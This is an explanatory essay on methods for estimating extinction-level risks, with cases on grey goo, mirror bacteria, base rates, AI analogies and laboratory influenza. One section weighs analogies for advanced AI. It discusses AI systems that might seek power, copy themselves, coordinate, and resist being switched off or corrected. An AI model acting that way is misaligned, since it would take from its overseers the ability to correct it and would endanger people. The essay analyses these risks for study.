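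The limit in the 4°C column also applies only to replicators that avoid notice. They could work faster by heating the planet more, and the extra heat would not save anyone. Freitas argued that replicators would have to be either slow or conspicuous, so people who were watching would have time to respond with defensive machines of similar sophistication. He thought people's readiness to stop the replicators was the most important limit. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whose objection Freitas and Merkle record, distrusted such defences. In a 2000 article, he had warned that a shield of this kind might itself attack the biosphere. The physical limits would give people some time to respond, but the defensive machines they would need are as hypothetical as the replicators.

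### Whether anyone could build it, and why they would

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, thought the machines were impossible. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". Real fingers, he said, would be made of atoms, so they would be too thick for the space and would stick to whatever they held. Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already assemble proteins precisely without them.

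*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced their final exchange, which appeared that December in *Chemical & Engineering News*. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work in water, he said, and chemistry in water cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would need neither enzymes nor water, because they would push reactive molecules together mechanically. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together does not control how they react, since the surrounding atoms matter too.

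Neither Drexler nor Smalley could point to a working device or to a proof that one was impossible. Smalley's objection is serious for dry machines made of diamond, but it does not rule out self-replication in water, which bacteria do all the time. Even if Drexler was right about the chemistry, he had not shown that a machine could survive outdoors and consume whatever it landed on. Freitas thought building such a machine would take a long and deliberate effort.

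The next year Drexler himself questioned whether anyone would want such a machine. He and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, and he summarised its message in Drexler (2004), *You have been 'grey gooed'*: non-replicating systems are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. A factory bolted to a desk and supplied with special chemicals could make parts for more factories, so production could grow exponentially without any device that could move around or live off natural materials.

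Phoenix and Drexler accepted that physics permits runaway replicators. Their argument lowers the estimated chance that somebody builds one, especially by accident, but not the chance of catastrophe if somebody does. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had said that grey goo could result from a simple laboratory accident. If the useful machines cannot live outdoors, an accident with one of them cannot start runaway replication. Someone who wanted a weapon could still try to build a replicator, though Phoenix and Drexler thought other weapons would be easier to make and more attractive to fund.

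### Bacteria in the mirror

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands, a property called handedness, or chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. Handedness matters because molecules have to fit together. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to the way her left glove won't fit her right hand. Some simple molecules, such as water and carbon dioxide, are identical to their mirror images and so have no handedness.

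In a mirror bacterium, every molecule that has a handedness would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. In December 2024, 38 researchers, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, argued that nobody should. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), was published in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, gives 10 to 30 years, with an investment of about half a billion dollars.

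The group had an advantage over Drexler, who had to calculate whether his machines could work at all. For practical purposes, chemistry works the same way in mirror image, so a mirror bacterium would grow as the original does if its food were also mirror-image or had no handedness. How it would interact with ordinary life is uncertain. The argument that it would be dangerous has four premises, some much better supported than others.

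**It could feed.** Experiments show that many common bacteria grow well on nutrients without handedness, so by symmetry their mirror versions would too. Adamala and colleagues say such nutrients are plentiful enough to sustain them in many natural environments, including inside animals. It is less clear whether a mirror bacterium could compete for these nutrients, because it could not use much of the food available to its rivals. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes this as an initial metabolic disadvantage.

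**Mirror bacteria could evade immune systems.** Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which helps start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Other research shows that ordinary bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, and that healthy animals clear them. Adamala and colleagues infer that an animal might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed it. No experiment has tested this with a whole mirror bacterium. There is even less evidence for plants and invertebrates.

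The defences would probably not fail completely. Some natural bacteria, including the one that causes anthrax, have mirror amino acids in their outer coats. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine made from the anthrax coat that produced antibodies without the usual help from T cells, and these antibodies helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. According to the paper, though, relying on this kind of response for survival would probably not be ideal. British government science advisers noted that the reversed structure might also make it harder for mirror bacteria to infect ordinary cells, according to a Russian-language report, kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Adamala and colleagues gave a partial answer, that a microbe facing little resistance may not need any special means of attack and could do harm simply by growing.

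**It would have few natural enemies.** This premise is strongest for phages, the viruses that kill bacteria, because they reproduce using their victim's machinery and could not use reversed machinery. Adamala and colleagues say only that mirror bacteria "may" resist larger predators and antibiotics made by competing microbes. A forum post, *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation*, challenges the premise by citing enzymes that flip the handedness of amino acids and ordinary bacteria that can break down mirror glucose. A reply points out that the technical report already discusses these matters. The post weakens the premise only a little, also because an organism that can digest a mirror molecule may not be able to catch and kill a living mirror cell.

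The premise that mirror bacteria would spread rests almost entirely on inference. Adamala and colleagues reason that if the other premises hold, mirror bacteria could behave like an invasive species with few predators, travelling inside their hosts and adapting as they went. Invasions depend on details of the local environment that are hard to predict even for organisms ecologists can study. The group says only that it cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

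That would be a catastrophe by any definition, but it is not a prediction of human extinction. The technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, warns that vulnerable plant and animal species might die out. Medicines might protect some people, but people who escaped infection would still need crops, and Adamala and colleagues doubt that any countermeasure could work across whole ecosystems. IFLScience reports that the biochemist Michael Kay, one of the 38, told the public that the group did not have enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. Anyone estimating a probability of extinction from the published argument would have to invent most of the inputs.

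### How the same fact first looked reassuring

Mirror life once seemed safe to some of the people who knew most about it. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that when *Wired* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror germs in 2010, his first answer was that they could not infect us. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that in *Regenesis* (2012), Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed that mirror life could be a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. In 2024 Church was one of the 38 who warned against creating mirror germs.

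Both conclusions start from the fact that mirror molecules interact poorly with ordinary ones. Church's first answer assumed that a germ has to interact with its victim to do harm, which is true of many germs. But the victim's defences also have to interact with the germ. If mismatched molecules block those defences and the germ can still find food, the mismatch helps the germ. This became clear without a new experiment, once immunologists and ecologists looked at a problem that mainly chemists and synthetic biologists had studied.

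Most of the group started out sceptical, so their change of mind is a reason to take the warning seriously. It also justifies some caution about the warning, because the same experts could have overlooked something that makes the risk smaller than they now think.

### Doubts and policy since 2024

In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisers include 11 of the *Science* authors. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record individual opinions, not a consensus. One speaker said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Participants asked how quickly an immune system would respond, whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, and whether predators would eat them. Kevin Esvelt and Vaughn Cooper, two of those who asked about predators, had signed the 2024 warning.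 Another participant mentioned survivorship bias. Biologists study the organisms that survived, and the fossil record is full of those that did not, so a new kind of organism might be more fragile than the living examples suggest.

*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that discussion has dwelt mostly on the dangers. Adamala and colleagues considered the benefits but thought them small, because useful mirror molecules for medicine can be made in other ways. They want work on those molecules to continue. They recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They ask funders not to support research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and governments to consider controls on some of the ingredients.

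Researchers seem to have accepted the main recommendation. According to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, Adamala said in 2025 that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to. Deciding which earlier steps to forbid is harder. At the National Academies workshop, one speaker asked for unambiguous technical milestones at which work would stop, and another thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

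*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a plan published by the research organisation RAND, gives priority to agreement with other scientific powers, especially China, because working only with allies could set off the race that the plan is meant to prevent. It also favours openness, because secrecy would be unworkable and destabilising. Homeland Security Newswire's summary, published under the same title, warns that some scientists may go ahead anyway because they reject the concerns or believe they can control the risk. It also says that adapting the rules as evidence comes in would give little protection, because there may be few early warnings and the first success might come too late for containment. The last point may be too strong, since a culture in a sealed flask would not yet be a release, but other people could repeat a method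 once somebody had shown that it worked. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026, kz24.news reports, and researchers and policy specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss mirror life.

These proposals are stricter than the rules from Asilomar, which biologists could relax after testing altered bacteria in the laboratory. A ban on making mirror bacteria prevents the most direct test of whether the ban is necessary. *Microbial Primer* suggests an indirect test, which is to grow ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients. By symmetry, an ordinary bacterium in a mirror-image environment fares exactly as a mirror bacterium would in an ordinary one, so researchers can measure how much the mismatch slows growth without making anything dangerous. They can also expose immune cells to single mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues support research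 on immune responses as long as it does not involve making mirror bacteria or their key components.

### Which assumption carried the risk

The danger from both grey goo and mirror bacteria comes from exponential growth that nothing stops, and Drexler's replicators would double about as fast as the fastest bacteria. The two cases differ in the reasons for believing that nothing would stop the growth.

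The imagined grey goo replicator had to be able to eat almost anything, survive outdoors and defeat every natural competitor. Drexler's calculations about molecular arms gave no evidence that a machine could do any of this. Critics spent years disputing whether the arms could work. Phoenix and Drexler did not settle that dispute, but they weakened the case for an accidental grey goo disaster by showing that a useful factory did not need the dangerous abilities.

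Mirror bacteria would be able to escape their enemies because their molecules are reversed. Even a builder who wanted only a harmless research organism would give it at least some of this ability, and could not leave it out the way Phoenix and Drexler left mobility out of their factory. A builder could add safeguards, such as making the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but Adamala and colleagues expect that evolution or human error could defeat these safeguards. That makes an accident more plausible than it was for grey goo. The weakest part of the argument is the inference from molecules that escape particular immune reactions to a whole organism that can overcome animals and ecosystems. Researchers can test parts of that inference in advance, but they have no safe way to test all of it.

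## Base rates and analogies borrowed from other cases

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria reasoned from how molecules and immune systems work. Another way to estimate a risk is to count how often comparable things have turned out badly, without analyzing the mechanism. The comparable cases make up a reference class, and the share of them with a given outcome is the base rate. The count for human extinction is zero in any class, but a long run of cases without extinction is still evidence. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out one way to estimate a probability from such a run.

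### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace supposed that an event has some fixed chance of happening on each trial, and that before any trials every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the event then happens s times in n trials, its probability on the next trial is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For an event that has never happened, this is 1/(n + 2). The probability that it happens at least once in the next m trials is

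m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Anyone applying the rule to extinction first has to decide what counts as a trial. It could be a year since the first nuclear weapons in 1945, a year since our species appeared, or an invention. The table uses round figures and assumes that people have made 1,000 major inventions so far and will make another 1,000 in the next century.

| Trial | Safe trials so far | Chance of extinction on the next trial | Chance over the next century |
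|---|---|---|---|
| A year since 1945 | 80 | 1.2% | 55% |
| A year of human existence | 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.05% |
| An invention | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

Every row uses the same fact, that humanity is still alive, yet the figures for the century differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The answer depends almost entirely on the choice of trial, because a century is longer than the nuclear age but only a tiny part of human history.

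The estimate also depends on the rule's starting assumption, which is a probability of 1/2 before the first trial, when n is zero. In 1945 the rule would have put the chance of extinction within a year at 1/2, and 80 years without extinction have lowered that to 1.2%. An unbuilt technology has had no trials, so the rule gives 1/2 whether the technology is a mirror bacterium or a new kind of kettle.

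### The reference class problem

Next year can be classed as a year of the nuclear age, a year in the life of a mammal species or a year in which people invent things. Each of these reference classes has a different base rate, and counting cases can't determine which class to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

Philosophers have often treated the reference class problem as a fatal flaw in the frequentist account of probability. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main accounts have versions of it, including the account that treats probabilities as credences. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling a probability a credence does not avoid the problem, because people still have to work out which objective considerations should constrain it. Someone who bases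 a 0.05% credence in extinction this century on the whole of human history has to explain why that is the right reference class.

According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can minimise the reference class problem across a large set of predictions but can't solve it for an individual case. These tools help an insurer with a million policies, but human extinction is an individual case.

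### Drawing inventions from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck, not wise policy. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and argues that many cities would then have been destroyed. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

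Bostrom gives no probability that the urn holds a black ball. He considers the question open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one. He also sets his threshold well short of extinction, counting any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

In the forum post *A toy model for technological existential risk*, RobertHarling (2020) combined the urn with Laplace's rule and took a black ball to mean extinction. Counting each year since the start of farming as a draw gave a 1% chance of drawing a black ball in the next century. Counting only the last 250 years gave 28%, counting years of human life lived since 1750 gave 62%, and counting world economic output gave 90%. He noticed that the size of the unit hardly mattered but had not worked out why. For large numbers,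 the formula is close to m/(n + m), where n is the number of past draws and m is the number in the next century. Counting output in millions of dollars instead of billions multiplies both by 1,000, so the ratio stays the same. The estimate therefore depends on the share of all these draws that falls in the next century, which is about 90% for economic output growing at 2% a year.

In a reply to the post, Nuno Sempere objected that Laplace's rule makes every event certain eventually, no matter how many times it fails to happen. He would give some probability to the urn having no black balls. Someone who starts with even odds of that, and otherwise follows Laplace, would put the chance of a black ball in the next 100 draws at about 0.1% after 250 safe draws, compared with 28% under Laplace's rule alone.

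The model also assumes that people draw blindly. The astronomer Milan Ćirković disputes this in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that engineers develop each technology in steps from earlier ones, so people can map what lies ahead, identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a car mechanic, who doesn't need to know every part to have a good idea of which ones will fail.

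Inventors seem able to foresee some dangers, so drawing balls blindly from an urn is a poor description of invention. Szilard foresaw an atomic explosive in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would work, and biologists warned about mirror bacteria at least a decade before they expected anyone to be able to make them. This partial foresight doesn't imply that the risk is low. Church at first thought mirror germs could not infect us, and the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb missed a reaction in its fuel. People may also build a technology they know is dangerous, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

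The urn may not be well mixed either. RobertHarling suggests that black balls could lie further down because technology becomes more powerful over time, in which case a thousand safe draws from the top would be weak evidence about the rest. The count also leaves out near misses, so Laplace's rule treats nuclear weapons as a safe draw however likely nuclear war was. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding it, though scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low.

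### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

Counting works much better for natural hazards. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant chance μ of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of surviving that long would be

(1 − μ)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses the roughly 200,000 years that humans have survived to set an upper limit on the annual probability of extinction from natural causes. If that probability were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. The paper also considers observation selection effects and concludes that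 they are unlikely to have badly biased the limit.

For natural extinction risk, the choice of reference class does little harm because every reasonable class gives a low figure. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects ten estimates from Ord's work, based on evidence such as how long other human species lasted and how often mass extinctions occur. They range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 200,000 per year, and even the highest is only 0.05% per century.

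Humanity's survival for 200,000 years limits the estimated extinction risk only from hazards that were present throughout that time. Asteroids and volcanoes were, but nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. Even with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 35, humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving 80 years, so the same method sets only a weak limit on the risk from nuclear weapons. It sets no limit for an unbuilt technology, which could not have caused extinction in the past however dangerous it would be once built.

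### From small disasters to the largest one

Nobody has data on extinction, but there is plenty on smaller disasters. In 1995 researchers at the US Geological Survey described how to estimate the probability of rare catastrophes directly from the rate of smaller, more frequent ones. They fitted a power law, in which the number of events of at least size x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ for some constant a. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and it can be extended beyond the data to estimate the rate of larger events.

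Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, counted 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Their frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to the death toll, so events that kill at least 10% should have a rate of about 0.2% a year. Extending this pattern to 100%, or extinction, gives 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century.

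That extrapolates a long way from a line that already fits poorly at the other end. For events that kill at least 0.1%, the line gives a rate of 20% a year, but Steinhardt found 8%. The estimate also depends heavily on the slope. Steinhardt's figures correspond to a = 1, which makes an event 100 times as large 100 times as rare. With a = 2, it would be 10,000 times as rare, and the chance of extinction would fall from 0.02% to 0.0002% a year.

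The tail might not follow a power law. *One law to rule them all?* quotes researchers who tested a range of claimed power laws and could reject seven of them. They could rule out a log-normal distribution, which has a thinner tail, for only one data set. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) also notes that a power law typically holds only over a limited range, usually because the smallest events escape detection and the size of the system limits the largest.

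The choice of distribution can greatly change an estimate of extinction risk based on past deaths. A 2024 forum post, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, took annual deaths from armed conflict from 1400 to 2000, as a share of the world's population, and fitted 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of those years. The median yearly chance of extinction was zero, but the 95th percentile was about 5%. At 5% a year, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving those six centuries.

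He then fitted only power laws, using smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. The estimated yearly chance of extinction fell from roughly 1 in 8,000 with about half the years to about 1 in 100 billion with only the 32 deadliest. He prefers the lower figure because the deadliest years come closest to extinction, and because deaths can't exceed the population.

This is a reasonable argument for using the tail, but 32 years are less data than they seem. The deadliest years came in the first half of the seventeenth century, largely because of the Thirty Years' War, so many of the 32 may belong to a single war. Those years rank highest only because the post corrects for missing records. The researcher who compiled the data suggested the correction and described it as "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Without it, the deadliest years fall in the two world wars. Even with the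 correction, conflict killed about 1% of the world's population in the worst year, so every one of these fits has to extrapolate a hundredfold to reach extinction.

Even a perfect fit would describe only how wars killed people up to 2000. A weapon that works differently may not follow the same curve.

### What makes an analogy strong

Sometimes people have only one or two comparable cases, too few for a base rate, and argue by analogy instead. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between a familiar case and a new one from the causal relations among features within each case. An analogy supports a prediction only if the shared features are causally connected to the outcome in the familiar case, and the new case doesn't differ in anything essential to that connection.

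Paul Bartha developed a similar test in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). An analogy passes if there is a clear connection in the familiar case, reason to think the connection could also hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the two cases. Passing makes the conclusion plausible enough to investigate, but doesn't establish how probable it is.

Sagan's comparison between dust on Mars and smoke on Earth works well because both block sunlight. The comparison between cosmic rays and colliders works less well for strangelets, because those from a collider could be much slower than those from cosmic rays, and speed affects the step that makes them dangerous.

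### Two analogies for advanced AI

People who fear advanced AI often compare it to a more capable species that displaces others. Freitas-Groff quotes Bostrom's version, in which the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and the fate of humans could likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence.

Human intelligence did help cause the extinction of other species. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, around a third of mammal species died out, including nearly all the largest. Steinhardt, following a review, attributes this mainly to people and partly to climate change. But intelligence alone doesn't explain the human role. People hunted efficiently, lived in many regions and ate a varied diet, so they could hunt one species to extinction while living on others. They also burned habitats and brought dogs and rats with them. Joe Carlsmith, whom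 Freitas-Groff also quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice has never depended on them.

An AI system would not hunt people for food, but Freitas-Groff answers that hunting is one example of a species expanding and using resources without regard to its neighbours, which an AI system could also do. The analogy then holds only if the system would want resources and disregard people. The most important difference is that people design AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like. How much this helps depends on whether designers can give a system the aims they intend.

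Southern Africa and Arabia lost about 5% of their large mammal species, but North America lost 66%. African mammals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences. If the analogy holds at all, it suggests that people would be in less danger from systems that became more capable gradually.

Sceptics are more likely to compare AI to a general-purpose technology such as electricity, which spreads through the whole economy. Electricity killed people and destroyed jobs, but people learned to insulate wires and write building codes. AI shares many features with electricity. For example, companies build and sell both, and governments can regulate both. But electricity became safer because people could see the harm and correct it, which they could do because a power station has no aims and doesn't resist being switched off. If an advanced AI system did resist, that would be a critical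 difference.

Steinhardt argues that a technology being new is little reason to expect a catastrophe, because none of the many technologies invented so far has caused one by his definition. That claim depends on how one assigns causes, since his list of catastrophes includes the world wars, in which industrial weapons did much of the killing. But he doesn't think AI is an ordinary technology. Most past catastrophes involved something global in scale from the start, something that copies itself, or groups of people who coordinate to gain land, resources or power. AI systems can copy themselves and learn to coordinate, and they may seek power.

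Both analogies therefore leave open whether advanced AI would pursue its own aims and prevent people from correcting it. Evidence from existing AI systems bears on this question more directly than the comparisons with mammoths or electricity do.

### How far the numbers spread

Freitas-Groff collected dozens of reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans, and calculated a prior from each. The species analogy alone produces very different figures, depending on which species count as more capable than those before them. He knew of no extinctions that other apes or monkeys had caused, so he divided the human figures by 8, the number of great ape species, or by 450, the number of primate species.

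| Extinctions | Humans alone | Average great ape species | Average primate species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large animal species lost after humans arrived | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species lost after humans arrived | 34% | 4% | 0.08% |
| Mammal species that may die out within 100 years | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

The figures differ by a factor of about 1,400, even though they all come from the same analogy. None is adjusted for the traits that make a species vulnerable. Large, slow-breeding animals died out far more often than small ones. Humans are fairly large and slow to breed, but they are also numerous, widespread and adaptable.

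His other classes widen the range of estimates. For inventions that might once have seemed capable of ending humanity, he replaced Laplace's starting assumption with one that gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2) after n safe inventions. The result is between 0.6% and 6%, which implies he counted about 80 such inventions under one definition and about 7 under another. Known threats such as asteroids and biological attacks gave at most 0.06% over 50 years.

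His priors for extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Averaging them hardly helps, because the arithmetic mean is about 4% and the geometric mean is about 0.03%. Very small numbers pull down a geometric mean much more than an arithmetic one. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but the geometric mean is 0.1%.

Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and doesn't offer the priors as final. He draws two modest conclusions, that the risk is large enough to care about without a far-fetched argument, and that most reference classes don't support a probability of doom above 50%. The first conclusion depends on taking the species or invention classes seriously, because the class of known threats would not support it.

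### The outside view and the inside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team that was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one of them recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team finished after eight years. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called the team's own forecast an inside view because it was based on the details of the project. A forecast based on the record of similar teams would be an outside view. In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, they wrote that when both methods are applied with equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

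There are good reasons to trust the outside view. Each added detail makes an account of a disaster feel more convincing, even though it makes the account less probable. Steinhardt adds that such stories tend to have short, simple chains of causes, unlike real catastrophes. The biologists of 1974 knew more than anyone about recombinant DNA, yet they seem to have overestimated the danger of most experiments. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* similarly argues that very deadly years remained rare between 1400 and 2000 even though weapons improved enormously, so a claim that the next weapon will be different needs extraordinary evidence.

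Defenders of the inside view can reply that Kahneman's team had a record of other teams doing much the same thing, with known results, but nobody has such a record for unbuilt technologies that might kill everyone. Assuming that base rates will work as well for these technologies as they did for a curriculum already involves choosing a reference class. Understanding a mechanism can also show that a case doesn't belong with the others. In 1933, anyone who went by the record of attempts to get power from atoms would have agreed with Rutherford, but Szilard's chain reaction relied on a different mechanism.

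The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end conversations. Others call the result "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with a different class. Freitas-Groff accepts that a reference class should only start the discussion. He suggests taking a prior from the class and multiplying its odds by a factor for the strength of the inside argument. This factor is the probability that the argument would look this convincing if the danger were real, divided by the probability that it would look this convincing if the danger were not real.

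Suppose an argument multiplies the odds of extinction by 20. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 ends at about 0.2%, while someone who starts at 1 in 6 ends at 80%, even though they agree about the argument. A stronger argument would bring them closer. If a physicist's calculation cut the odds of the atmosphere igniting by a factor of 1,000, even a person who began at 1 in 6 would end at about 0.02%. The choice of reference class hardly matters when the inside view rests on well-tested physics, but for advanced AI neither side has an argument that strong.

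## Breaking a catastrophe into steps and multiplying

An inside view of a disaster is usually a story in which several things go wrong, one after another. To get a probability from the story, an analyst writes it as a chain of events, estimates how likely each event is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. The three-factor formula for extinction risk is a chain of this kind.

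Beard and colleagues point out that the method can be used for an unprecedented disaster if the disaster's steps have precedents. For example, the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the chance of a nuclear war starting from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four events.

Since the multiplication is exact, a wrong answer must come from a wrong probability or from a route to disaster that the chain leaves out.

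### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A chain describes a single route to a disaster, while a fault tree can include many. The analyst starts from the disaster, known as the top event, and works backwards to its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear reactors. That study also used event trees, which run forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes.

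Suppose a dangerous microbe has a 2% chance of leaving a laboratory by accident and a 1% chance of leaving because somebody steals it, and that either event starts an epidemic one time in ten. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298

and the chance of an epidemic is about 0.3%. A chain that followed only the accident would give 0.2%.

A fault tree contains only the routes to failure that somebody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues note that the method assumes people can list the ways a system might fail. That assumption works for a reactor, whose parts engineers know well, but it works poorly for general-purpose AI systems.

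A Bayesian network is better at showing how events influence one another. It is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, and for each event it has a table of probabilities covering every combination of that event's direct causes. Imagine a laboratory with two safeguards. There is an 80% chance that it is well run, in which case each safeguard fails 5% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is badly run, in which case each fails half the time. Overall, each safeguard has a 14% chance of failing. Multiplying 14% by 14% suggests that both will fail 2% of the time, but the right answer is

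0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.052

or 5.2%. If the first safeguard fails, the laboratory is probably badly run, so the chance that the second fails rises from 14% to 37%. An analyst who multiplied 14% by 37% would get the right answer without a network. The network makes it harder to forget that the second number has changed, and it lets people update the whole estimate when they see one part fail. The drawback is that it needs many more numbers. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities.

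### One model, two answers on influenza

A dispute about laboratory-made influenza shows how much can go wrong in a chain of only two steps. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The viruses existed, but nobody knew whether one would spread among people. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a 2025 review, Fouchier and other influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work, and the pause lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for this research.

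That December, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk as

P(pandemic) = P(a worker catches the virus) × P(it spreads widely | a worker catches it)

American laboratories working with dangerous microbes reported 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at the relevant safety level, or about 0.2% a year. Simple outbreak models put the chance that such an infection spreads widely between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a risk of a widespread outbreak of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

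A month later Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same two factors and concluded that an infection at his laboratory would spread to others far less than once in 33 billion years. For a laboratory with ten workers, his figures come to between 2.5 × 10⁻¹² and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The whole gap comes from eight changes to the inputs:

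| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the 4 involved a virus, so he used "less than 1" |
| Ten workers instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Number of people with access to his laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinating workers | 2.9 | 65% effectiveness in healthy adults |
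| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | About 80% effectiveness |
| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption |
| Quarantine | 100 | At most one contact instead of about 100 |
| Virus spreads less easily between people | 2 | Assumption, based on ferrets |

Three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for a factor of 100,000. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the 10 arbitrary. They thought drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker at most 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times, and they saw no data behind the 100 for quarantine. Replacing the 100 for drugs and vaccination with 8 and dropping the 100 for quarantine shrinks the gap from 40 million to about 30,000, even if Fouchier is right about everything else.

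They also accused him of counting some protections twice. Many of the workers in the American record already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% was largely the rate of infections that occurred despite those protections. By a standard statistical rule that they cite, the rate of virus infections could be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, even though none occurred in 2,044 laboratory-years. The record therefore doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044, and the upper limit is hardly lower than the 0.2% they started from.

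Their most important objection was that the safeguards could fail together. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure, and in most past laboratory infections nobody could identify a direct cause. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out material without realising it was dangerous, so the sending laboratory's precautions could not protect the recipients.

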